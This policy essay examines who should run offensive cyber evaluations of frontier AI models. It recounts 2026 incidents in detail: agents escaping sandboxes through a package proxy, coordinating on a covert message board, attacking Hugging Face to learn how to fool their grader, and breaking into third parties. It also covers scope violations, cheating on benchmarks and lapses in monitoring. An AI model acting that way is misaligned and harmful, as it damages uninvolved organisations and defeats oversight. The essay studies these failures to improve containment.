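# Who Should Run Offensive Cyber Evaluations of Frontier AI Models, and Under What Controls

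## What an offensive cyber evaluation is and what its tester needs

An offensive cyber evaluation tests how well an AI model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. AI companies run these tests on their own models, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) run them on the public's behalf, and specialist security firms run them under contract. The results inform decisions about when to release a model, what protections it should have, and how urgently everyone else should patch their software. Unlike most AI tests, these require a model that is capable of attacking systems and has some of its restraints removed, and its attacks can affect people who never agreed to take part. In 2026, this happened in tests run by all three kinds of organization.

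### One run, from prompt to score

The basic exercise is the capture-the-flag task, which testers borrowed from human hacking competitions. The attacker must retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, from a target system.

In a hypothetical evaluation, a task writer builds a website for a bicycle shop, plants a flaw in its login page, and saves the flag, a string of 32 letters and digits, in a file that only the shop's administrator can open. The tester puts the shop's server on a private network with one other machine, which the model will work from. Both machines are inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep activity inside it from affecting anything outside.

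A language model by itself only produces text. The tester turns it into an agent by giving it tools, in this case a command line on the second machine. Each command the model writes runs on that machine, the output goes back to the model, and the model writes its next command. The opening prompt gives the agent its goal, the address of the shop's server and rules that set the scope, meaning the systems and methods the tester has authorised. Here the agent may use any method to attack the shop's server, but it may not touch the scoring software or look up the solution online.

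The agent scans the server and finds the login page. It types a quotation mark into the username box and gets a database error, which suggests that the page puts whatever a visitor types straight into a database query. So it types a fragment of a query, and the database returns the shop's passwords in scrambled form. The agent scrambles a long list of common passwords in the same way until one matches the administrator's, logs in, opens the file and submits the string. A scoring program compares the string with the real flag and marks the task as solved. The tester repeats this run, perhaps ten times, and reports the share of runs that succeeded.

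Somebody still has to read the transcript, the record of what the agent wrote, reasoned and did. An agent that found the flag in the scoring program's files would get the same mark as one that broke into the shop, so the mark would not measure hacking skill. Every model covered in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* sometimes tried to go outside the scope or break the rules. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that were not the target, and probed the evaluation software for leaks. Asking them about it afterwards did not help much, because they described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result.

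A capture-the-flag task usually isolates one or two skills. To test a whole attack, testers use a cyber range, a simulated network of machines built to be attacked. AISI has one called "The Last Ones", a corporate network of about 20 machines on which the agent must complete 32 steps in sequence. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete them.

### Reduced safeguards, internet access and test escapes

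Companies usually release their models with cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous hacking work. If the tester left these on, a failed run in the bicycle shop might mean that the model could not find the flaw, or only that the filter stopped it from trying. Switching the classifiers off rules out the second explanation. It also covers the worst case, in which somebody steals or leaks the model and runs it without any filter. However, the resulting score applies to a configuration the public cannot buy.

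The reason for allowing internet access is similar. Human attackers download tools and look things up, and an agent without a connection may fail because it lacks a program that any criminal could download in seconds. AISI's *Incident Report* gives both reasons for the institute's set-up, which combined open internet access with disabled classifiers, and says such choices have been common in the field.

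Together, though, they remove two of the safeguards that normally keep an attack from reaching a stranger. The sandbox, the wording of the rules and the model's own training remain, but the cheating results suggest that the rules and training aren't reliable. A test escape is any case in which a test affects systems or people outside its scope. It can happen in three ways, each of which the bicycle shop can illustrate.

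Even if the tester has sealed the network properly, the agent may break out by exploiting a flaw it discovers in the sandbox software. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes the July 2026 intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face as such a case, in which a model found new vulnerabilities, left its test environment and entered another company's live network.

Or the tester may try to seal the network but get a setting wrong, leaving a connection to the internet open. The agent looks for the shop's server, reaches a real shop instead and attacks it. The agent has defeated no security measure, and it may have no indication that the target is real.

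Finally, the agent may misuse access it has been given. For example, a tester might let it go online to download a password-guessing tool, and it might use the connection to send a malicious file to a stranger. AISI's incident in July 2026 was of this type, and the institute says that no model escaped its sandbox.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A stronger sandbox would do nothing about a connection the tester opened on purpose. An outbound network control, a technical limit on which outside addresses a test machine can reach, would help in that case and also catch many configuration mistakes. However, a sufficiently good hacker might break through it.

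### What a valid score requires

The tester needs access to the right version of the model, ideally before release. After AISI published its results on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it received a newer checkpoint (a later saved state of the same model). *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from AISI, reports that the newer checkpoint solved a range called "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Testing only the earlier checkpoint would have missed this capability. Outside testers depend on the developer for this access. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) observes that the companies hold the models, logs and data, and so largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees.

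The tasks need expert authors. AISI's suite has 95 capture-the-flag tasks at four levels of difficulty, and according to The Decoder it built the advanced ones with two security firms, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular. Measuring difficulty also takes experts, because AISI rates each task by how long a human specialist would need. It timed people on only a little over a third of the tasks, and the other times are estimates. Badly made tasks can be dangerous as well as misleading. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks, including misconfigured ones, push agents towards methods outside the scope.

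A tester also needs a computing budget. Testers cap how much an agent may do in a run, usually by counting tokens, the short fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's briefing *More compute, more capability*, which MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) dates to early July, shows that the cap can decide the result. It reports runs of the same tasks at budgets from low to very high. Models solved around 8% of the cyber tasks only when the budget reached 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks took up to 50 million. No model finished "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens.

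AISI summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models in the study, increasing the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million raised the estimate from about 2 hours to about 14. The low cap underestimates ability most on long tasks, which matter most, because they need more tokens and are cut off first. Newer models also gain more from a larger budget than older ones. Among models released over the preceding year, measured progress was about 60% faster at the higher cap.

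An earlier study with Irregular, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. There is thus no obvious place to stop, and each further gain costs twice as much as the one before. The sums are still small for organizations in this field. At 50 million tokens, the average run cost AISI about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. At that average, ten attempts at each of 95 tasks would cost $9,500. The price of tokens seems unlikely to rule out any of the three kinds of tester, though a tester in a hurry may still set the cap too low. As a remedy, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) sensibly proposes that evaluators report capability as a function of the compute spent, together with the rules of the test, rather than as one number.

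The hardest requirement to meet at present is a supply of tasks that models have not mastered. A test is saturated when every strong model scores near 100%, because the scores no longer show which of those models is better at hacking. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* traces how testers have moved from multiple-choice questions to capture-the-flag tasks to scenarios that chain many steps together, with models catching up each time. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that the company's agents had passed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*). *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that by November 2026 scores above 80% were common on the public benchmarks NYU CTF, Cybench and CyberGym.

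Private tests have stayed useful only a little longer. By May 2026 Mythos Preview was solving all six of AISI's longest tasks every time, even when capped at 2.5 million tokens. AISI kept that cap partly because, without it, success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon. The institute could therefore keep comparing models only by limiting their tokens, which is fine for plotting a trend but bad for finding out what a model can do.

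AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, "Zero Energy", has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, with safeguards disabled. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) cautions that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by contrast, found limits on other targets: GPT-6 Astra could consistently exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of them but could not break into fully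 hardened ones.

As tests saturate, testers therefore move to more realistic targets and longer runs with more tools. These changes make the scores more informative, but they also make a model more likely to escape the test environment.

Even a valid score measures capability, not risk. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) point out that a risk assessment must also account for how often attackers would use a capability and how much damage would follow. They note that models could write convincing phishing emails by 2023, yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in reported phishing that year. Their reassuring conclusions about the models available when they wrote are now badly out of date, but their reasoning about risk still holds.

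### Who tests, and who should write the tests

The three kinds of tester use the results for different purposes. A company uses them to classify its own model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for instance, sets levels of dangerous capability, and OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments of Astra, it could not rule out the "critical" level for cyber. A government institute uses results to warn people. AISI tracks progress to help governments prepare, and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British businesses. A contractor such as Irregular sells tests and findings to companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which use them in their own assessments. Irregular also works for governments, and its early access to new models helps it write the next set of tests.

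The most systematic attempt to divide up the work comes from Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*. They distinguish four approaches to developing an evaluation:

- A government institute develops it alone. This offers independence, information security and access to classified material, but it is expensive and does little to build up other testers.
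- A government institute develops it jointly with contracted experts. The institute gains specialist skill and keeps oversight, at some cost in coordination.
- Governments or AI companies fund third parties to develop it independently. This encourages experiment and replication, with less control over quality.
- An AI company develops it. The company has the expertise and can do the work cheaply, but it has an interest in the answer.

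To choose among them they offer a set of criteria. The abstract gives the number as nine, though the section that defines them has eight numbered entries. Four concern the risk:

- how rare the necessary subject expertise is;
- whether the work needs sensitive information or security clearances;
- how urgently anyone needs the evaluation;
- how well the developer's incentives match the public interest in preventing the harm.

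The other four concern the method:

- how much access to the model the developer needs;
- what development costs;
- what technical skill the method demands;
- how easily a public body could verify that the finished evaluation works.

Thurnherr and colleagues apply these in two steps. They first ask who is capable of the job, then which of them is most suitable, given speed, independence and the chance of catching a bad evaluation.

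One of their worked examples is testing for cyber misuse with "black box" methods, in which the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. They rate both the skill required and the sensitivity of the information as medium, and say the method needs no special access to the model. They recommend that public bodies fund third parties, and perhaps also require companies to develop evaluations that outsiders can verify.

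Those ratings date from January 2025, and the ones for skill and access now look too low. Writing a task that still challenges the best models takes a very good hacker, who can't easily tell whether it does without trying it on an unreleased model with the classifiers off. Expertise and model access therefore probably matter most for cyber work. Incentives and verifiability come next and should be considered together. A flag is unusually easy to check, which ought to make company-written tests more acceptable here than in biology. But a company that wanted a low score could get one by setting a tight token cap, without falsifying anything, and reviewers would see nothing suspicious in the transcripts. Clearances matter for some targets, such as critical infrastructure, but much less for simple ones such as a flawed login page.

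All of this concerns who writes the test. Running it is a separate job, often done by a different organisation. AISI, for example, runs tasks that Irregular helped to build, and AI companies run Irregular's tests on their own models. The jobs overlap because whoever reads the transcripts has to know the intended solution to recognise a shortcut, and Thurnherr and colleagues note that interpreting a result may require detailed knowledge of how the developers built the test. But none of their criteria covers whether an organisation can contain an attack, which is reasonable for a paper about development, since writing a task endangers nobody. The organisation running the test is operating an attacker with its filters off and possibly a live internet connection. That organisation needs a sandbox the model can't escape, outbound network controls that somebody has checked, and a person or program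 that watches the run and can stop it.

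## Testing inside the lab: OpenAI and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running its own models on its own machines. It had the earliest possible access to the models, held the transcripts, and could have stopped the test at any time. People who want AI companies to run offensive cyber evaluations themselves usually cite these advantages, so this section covers what OpenAI did with each one.

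### ExploitGym and the sandbox around it

The test OpenAI ran was a benchmark called ExploitGym. According to *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), university researchers designed it, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave feedback, arranged access to their models and helped with some of the experiments. It has 898 tasks, each built on a real vulnerability in widely used software. Of these, 520 come from ordinary programs, 185 from the JavaScript engine in Chrome and related browsers, and 193 from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

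The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. Triggering the flaw may only crash the program, so the agent has to build an attack that uses the flaw to run its own commands with privileges it should not have, and prove it by retrieving a flag. The flag alone does not count as success, so a second AI agent reads the transcript and judges whether the first one used the intended flaw or found a shortcut.

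Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120, with safeguards disabled and a two-hour limit. Most of the benchmark was still unsolved in May 2026, which made it attractive to OpenAI, whose models were saturating other benchmarks.

Two OpenAI models took part in the July intrusion. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research prototype of about the same size. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, only a few employees used the prototype, which the company had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release.

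Both models ran without cyber classifiers. OpenAI also left out two protections that its products normally have: standing instructions to stay within bounds, and an automatic reviewer that checks risky actions before they happen. It gave the agents a range of token budgets, some far larger than any customer can get.

The sandbox was supposed to make all this safe. Each agent worked in its own container, with no direct internet connection and no approved way to talk to the agents on other tasks. But agents often need to install software packages. OpenAI supplied these through Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI hosted on its internal network. The agents could reach Artifactory, which could reach the internet to fetch packages.

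This is a sensible way to let ordinary software download a few files without opening the whole network. But the isolation of OpenAI's sandbox depended on Artifactory having no flaw that an agent could exploit, and OpenAI had assigned the agents inside it to exploit flaws.

### Warnings from May to early July

The trouble started in training, about two months before the intrusion. On 8 May OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on several web links. The agent had no internet access, so the task was unintentionally impossible. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed. On 12 May another agent, which was missing a file, left a note on Artifactory asking whether anyone else had it. The next day other agents began finding such notes and adding their own, using Artifactory as an improvised message board.

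By 26 May, agents had found a way to the internet through Artifactory. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and saw forbidden internet access. Also on 26 May, agents in a separate research workload were using OpenAI's controlled browsing service when they found login tokens for Hugging Face accounts, which six users had apparently left exposed in public. The agents used the tokens to create material on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence that this episode contributed to the July intrusion. Still, more than six weeks before the main attack, agents had already broken one barrier and misused a permitted connection.

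The next warning came from the cyber tests. On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of Artifactory. On 27 June, a security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to scanning activity inside its research network. The responders' diagnosis was largely right. They traced the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff then advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the evaluation.

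It continued for another week, until the agents' heavy use of Artifactory brought the service down late on 4 July. On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident. Responders found an administrator account the agents had created, took the server offline, and revoked the agents' credentials. Over that day and the next they closed the known route to administrator control and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. On 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog.

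This was a competent response to a compromised server. However, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that a message board existed or understand why agents talking to each other mattered, even though the responders of 27 June had identified the board. So the company repaired the server and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July with the same kind of agents. A few minutes after midnight UTC on 8 July, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents were on the internet again.

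Sabin's main finding in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) was that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI does not really dispute this, writing in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

### The intrusion and its discovery

On 8 July, agents stuck on their tasks set up a new message board. About 1,200 agents eventually used it, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the outside research groups METR and Redwood Research.

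The agents had reached another outsider before Hugging Face. On 9 July an agent searching for ExploitGym solutions found an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running without requiring a login. The application hosted CyberGym, a related benchmark. The agent took control of it and found nothing that helped with its task, but agents kept using it as a base for reaching other systems. Modal says that its own platform and the isolation between its customers held.

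On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used credentials like these and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of the servers that process datasets for the site. They also took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Less than 13 hours after first running code on a single server, they had administrator access across several clusters of machines.

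At first OpenAI explained all this as an attempt to steal the answers. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that METR and Redwood found a stranger motive. The agents already knew how to generate a correct flag for any task, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and knew that a judge was supposed to check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's later account allows for both motives.

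OpenAI's internal version of the test did not have the judge the agents anticipated. It checked only the flag, so the agents could have submitted their forged flags and passed. In OpenAI's words, they "did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score." A grader like that counts a forged flag as a successful hack, which is one more reason to read the transcripts.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents and said that the model behind it was unknown. The company had recovered a log of more than 17,000 events and reported the incident to law enforcement. It had tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker, so it had to find an open-weight model to do the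 analysis. OpenAI had switched off filters of this kind for the agents that carried out the intrusion.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI finally raised an alert, about agents attacking OpenAI's own research infrastructure rather than the Hugging Face intrusion. Some of these agents used another internal model, from the same family as the forthcoming Astra. OpenAI started to shut down its ExploitGym evaluations that day.

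On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials as ones it had already replaced, and it had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. The two companies realised they were investigating the same incident. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted that its models were responsible.

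None of the alerts OpenAI has described was about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI found out about that attack because its agents later attacked OpenAI too, and because Hugging Face had kept good records.

### Which safeguards failed

On 9 July, OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet. The agent then got out through Artifactory. Blocking the direct path does little if agents can reach a service that has its own path to the internet, so testers have to treat every such service as part of the boundary.

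The second failure was in monitoring. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many of its largest training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents, but they did not run on these evaluations. This gap seems the hardest to excuse, because an agent that is permitted to attack and has its classifiers turned off needs more monitoring than one editing an employee's code.

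OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is believable, since the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing. One described its target as "external service unrelated" and carried on. But the estimate is OpenAI's own, made after it expanded its monitoring in response to the incident. An extra day's notice in July would also have helped only if somebody had then stopped the test. The June alert came two weeks before the breach and reached people who understood much of what they saw, but it did not prevent the breach.

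Two choices in the test's design also made an escape more likely. One was the selection of tasks. The benchmark's creators had suspected that some tasks were impossible, and OpenAI found that none of its models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If OpenAI is counting distinct tasks, at most about 15 of the other 700 came up there. Nearly all the agents that looked for help were working on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those tasks were probably impossible.

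Running the 198 tasks separately under tighter isolation seems better than deleting them. Nobody can tell an impossible task from a very hard one until a model solves the hard one, and new capability would show up on exactly these tasks. Agents also seem to need a way to report a broken task without being penalized. OpenAI says it is now training models to make such reports.

The other choice was the token budget. OpenAI found that agents given more reasoning effort were more likely to end up on the message board. The large budgets that AISI found necessary for an accurate score also give an agent that is stuck more time to look for a way out of the test environment. Testers need containment that holds at the budget they want to measure, because adjusting the budget alone can't resolve this conflict.

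After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises systems outside its scope during ExploitGym. Restoring the product instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI had removed could cut that tendency by a factor of more than 100. These experiments are preliminary, and OpenAI has not said whether this changed the hacking scores. A criminal with a stolen model would also write different instructions. Even so, measuring how well a model hacks obviously requires removing the classifiers that block hacking, but it may not require removing the instructions that keep the model within scope.

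### The case for keeping the work in-house

The incident gives fairly strong support to the argument from early access. Outside testers with pre-deployment access normally see models that are headed for release. The prototype that led the attack was not going to be released, yet it was able to break into another company from inside OpenAI's network. A policy that relied on outsiders to test models shortly before release would have missed it.

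Someone has to test such models while they exist only inside the company. The developer is the obvious candidate, but it doesn't have to test them alone. METR and Redwood staff worked on OpenAI's premises for six days after the incident, which suggests that outsiders could also work there before an incident occurs.

Full transcripts were also useful, but only in retrospect. OpenAI searched millions of records from training and testing and traced some of the July behaviour to its source. In one training task, an agent was supposed to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent obtained the original, copied it and was rewarded, which made similar behaviour more likely. A tester who sees only the finished model can observe the cheating but cannot trace it to a training task. METR and Redwood had about 1,300 transcripts with the raw reasoning because OpenAI chose to share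 them.

At the time of the attack, though, the transcripts protected nobody. The company had them and had not pointed its monitors at them.

A lab that tests its own models can also halt work on them, a step that an outside tester without legal powers could only recommend. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype and of the models derived from it. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and OpenAI said the work on safeguards had caused significant cost and delay.

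I don't think anyone can fairly call the pause a gesture, given what a delay costs a company in this race.

However, it came after the damage. On 27 June, on-call staff had the same power to stop but saw no need to use it.

### The case against, and Schneier's view

Commercial pressure is the most familiar objection to companies testing their own models, and there is now some direct evidence of it. On 29 September The New York Times reported that, months before the intrusion, two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives with concerns that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, and according to the employees the company added no security measures. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening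 of the story.

The employees are anonymous, and Marcus is hardly neutral, since he wants OpenAI's management replaced. But the reporters saw the messages, and the complaint was about the same gap that OpenAI later admitted. A company that sells the model it is testing loses money with every day of delay, while other people bear much of the harm from an escape.

The lost warnings are weaker evidence against in-house testing itself. A team saw something in late May, but the incident leaders did not hear what it meant. Responders saw more in June, and the leaders did not hear about that either. Government bodies and contractors can lose messages between teams just as easily. A separate organisation might have added someone with no stake in the schedule who had to be told and who could ask why the evaluation was still running.

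In-house testing carries a particular risk that the model will already be familiar with the sandbox from training. OpenAI trained and tested its models on shared infrastructure, and the prototype had gone through training during the weeks when agents could communicate with each other and reach the internet through Artifactory. OpenAI found that serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply during one of the prototype's training runs, as did probing of the surrounding systems. By July, the model had in effect practised on the sandbox that was supposed to contain it. An outside tester's sandbox might have been worse built, but the model would not have been familiar with it.

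The lack of an outside check is harder to dismiss. Before the incident, no outsider could have seen that the monitors were off. Afterwards OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to investigate, but it set the dates they could examine, could remove non-public information from what they published, and left its own response outside their remit. As a result, no independent party has published a check of OpenAI's account of the June decision. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) called the limits of that investigation "terrifying", which is a strong word, but the complaint is fair.

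Forlini points out that OpenAI has not published the prompt it gave the agents, so outsiders cannot judge how clearly it set the scope. A regulator might not be able to demand such information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, notes that Europe's rules may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

Hugging Face has had to ask for voluntary openness. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called for "radical transparency", including releasing details of the attack for others to study, and for $100 million of computing power to build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

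The security expert Bruce Schneier still believes that companies, even more than outside evaluators, should test what their models can do, as he said in an interview for Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities*. He regards refusing to test as the stupidest option because attackers will use these capabilities whether or not anyone has measured them. He also rejected the theory that AI companies stage such incidents to make their products look powerful.

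He was scathing about how the companies do the work, though, and openly harder on them than on the independent evaluators. When asked in effect whether the companies had to get better at security, he answered "God yes." He said OpenAI had "screwed up really badly", and he took the absence of any arrest for illegal hacking as a sign of how powerful the company is.

Schneier's position is coherent, but it depends heavily on the improvement. If companies must run the tests because only they hold the newest models, their containment has to be good before a test starts, and the intrusion gives little reason to take their word that it is. On 27 June, the evaluation kept running because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. OpenAI has since changed its rule for the most severe alerts, and responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the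 alarm is false. This makes pausing the default, but OpenAI's own staff still decide whether the activity continues.

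## Testing by a contractor: Irregular's work for four labs

Two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own test records for similar attacks. It found that its Claude models had broken into three real organisations during tests built by a contractor called Irregular. By 18 September, OpenAI, Meta and Google had also confirmed break-ins from Irregular's tests. Hiring an outside specialist is the obvious alternative for anyone who doubts that a lab can test its own models safely, and all four labs had hired Irregular.

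### What the labs buy

Irregular is a security company with offices in Israel and the United States. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026) names its founders as Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo. The company was still called Pattern Labs when its staff published *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), which sets out best practices for testing dangerous capabilities. Several leading labs use Irregular's testing platform, and the company has worked on Anthropic's models since at least February 2025, when it took part in the security evaluation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

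A typical job involves thousands of simulated attacks, according to *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular's post-mortem. Irregular runs the model the lab intends to release and at least one older model for comparison, and usually has 48 to 72 hours to deliver results.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company uses such firms because they supply more varied scenarios than it could build alone and provide an independent assessment of its models.

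### Anthropic's three incidents

In these tests, Irregular supplied the fictional companies and their networks, and Anthropic supplied the evaluation prompt and some of the surrounding software. The prompt described Claude as being in a simulation with no internet access, but did not specify which systems were in scope. The machines in Irregular's environment did have internet access, which neither company knew. As usual in such tests, Claude ran without cyber classifiers.

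Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found six that had led to a break-in, four of them against the same company.

Irregular had invented a company for Claude Opus 4.7 to attack, but the company's name matched a real domain. The flag was the name of a user of the fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions attacking the correct target without success. It then looked for anything else belonging to the company and found the real company's website. It downloaded the email addresses of the site's users, read their data and deleted an account, and stopped only when the site's backend no longer responded. Some accounts already in the database had names like "ctf@example.com", and Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had left them there.

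The second incident involved Claude Mythos 5 and PyPI, the public registry where most Python software is installed from. Mythos 5 read a document in the exercise with instructions for a fictional company's developers to install a certain package, and found that PyPI had no package by that name. If the model published a malicious package under that name, the company's machines would install it.

Publishing on PyPI required an account, which required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. Mythos 5 tried to get money for a phone number, including by looking for cryptocurrency, but failed. It then found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security vendors, which install new packages to check them for malware. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials,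 and Mythos 5 used them to get into the vendor's live database.

In the third incident, an unreleased research model was making normal progress when the environment shut down its target machine, as it did with all targets after 24 hours. The model scanned roughly 9,000 addresses looking for the target and broke into a third party's system by reading credentials from an exposed debugging page and injecting commands into a database query. It then downloaded files and installed a script that let it control the machine remotely.

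### What the models did when the targets looked real

In July Anthropic described what happened as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, arguing that Claude had been told there was no internet access and so mistook real systems for part of the exercise. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic partly withdrew that explanation. It admitted that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed, and concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

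Opus 4.7 identified the website as real but continued because it treated anything it could reach from the exercise under the right name as in scope. Anthropic tested this explanation by replaying parts of the run with altered evidence. Adding a registration record for a years-old business, which made the company look more real, had no effect. Adding a banner prohibiting access cut the share of replays in which Opus 4.7 touched the site from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining contact was reading. A direct note from the operator cut the share to zero.

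Mythos 5 is the more worrying case. Early on it reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it later wrongly concluded that the internet was simulated. One of its reasons was that the machines gave the year as 2026, which was correct. Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the run in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the output to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model clearly acknowledged such evidence in about 1% of its actions.

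Stronger hints made Mythos 5 more likely to say that the target might be real, but no less likely to proceed. It abandoned its original route to publishing the package only when a message flatly stated that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays. Reminding it of the scope worked 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time if three of its own turns had followed. This is a problem for testers who plan to state the scope only once, at the start of a run that may last well over a thousand actions.

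The research model did end its attack, but only long after it had spent about 50,000 tokens investigating whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of it. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company and declared the company out of scope. Anthropic's July post cautiously presented this as a sign that newer models behave better. But when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It might still have stopped later, but its good behaviour in the original run may have been luck.

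In a different, more encouraging experiment, Anthropic changed the instructions so that the model could end a broken task without penalty. The model then quit every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

### The fourth incident

In the fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally gave its target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable. The model recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to abort, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's software. It tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts, it found a way onto the internet, got into a third party's machine with a password it found in a file, collected more credentials, weakened the system's settings and read one person's private information. It stopped when its token budget ran out.

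Anthropic's July review missed this run because the AI agents used to find relevant transcripts overlooked a batch. Anthropic found the run in August while collecting transcripts for METR, which was to investigate the incidents independently. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as serious. The total is now four incidents and seven runs. In its assessment, Anthropic attributes all four incidents to "the same evaluation partner", which SecurityWeek identifies as Irregular.

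The seven runs do not give a failure rate for Irregular, because Anthropic has not said how many of its runs used Irregular's environments. Irregular itself estimates fewer than one incident per 10,000 advanced simulations. Even a rate somewhat below that could produce a break-in every few jobs when a single job involves thousands of simulations.

### OpenAI, Meta and Google

The other three labs have published much less. OpenAI (2026) says that the name of its model's fictional target also matched a real domain, and that the model had also been told it had no internet access. The model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. Irregular found no effects beyond that site's own data.

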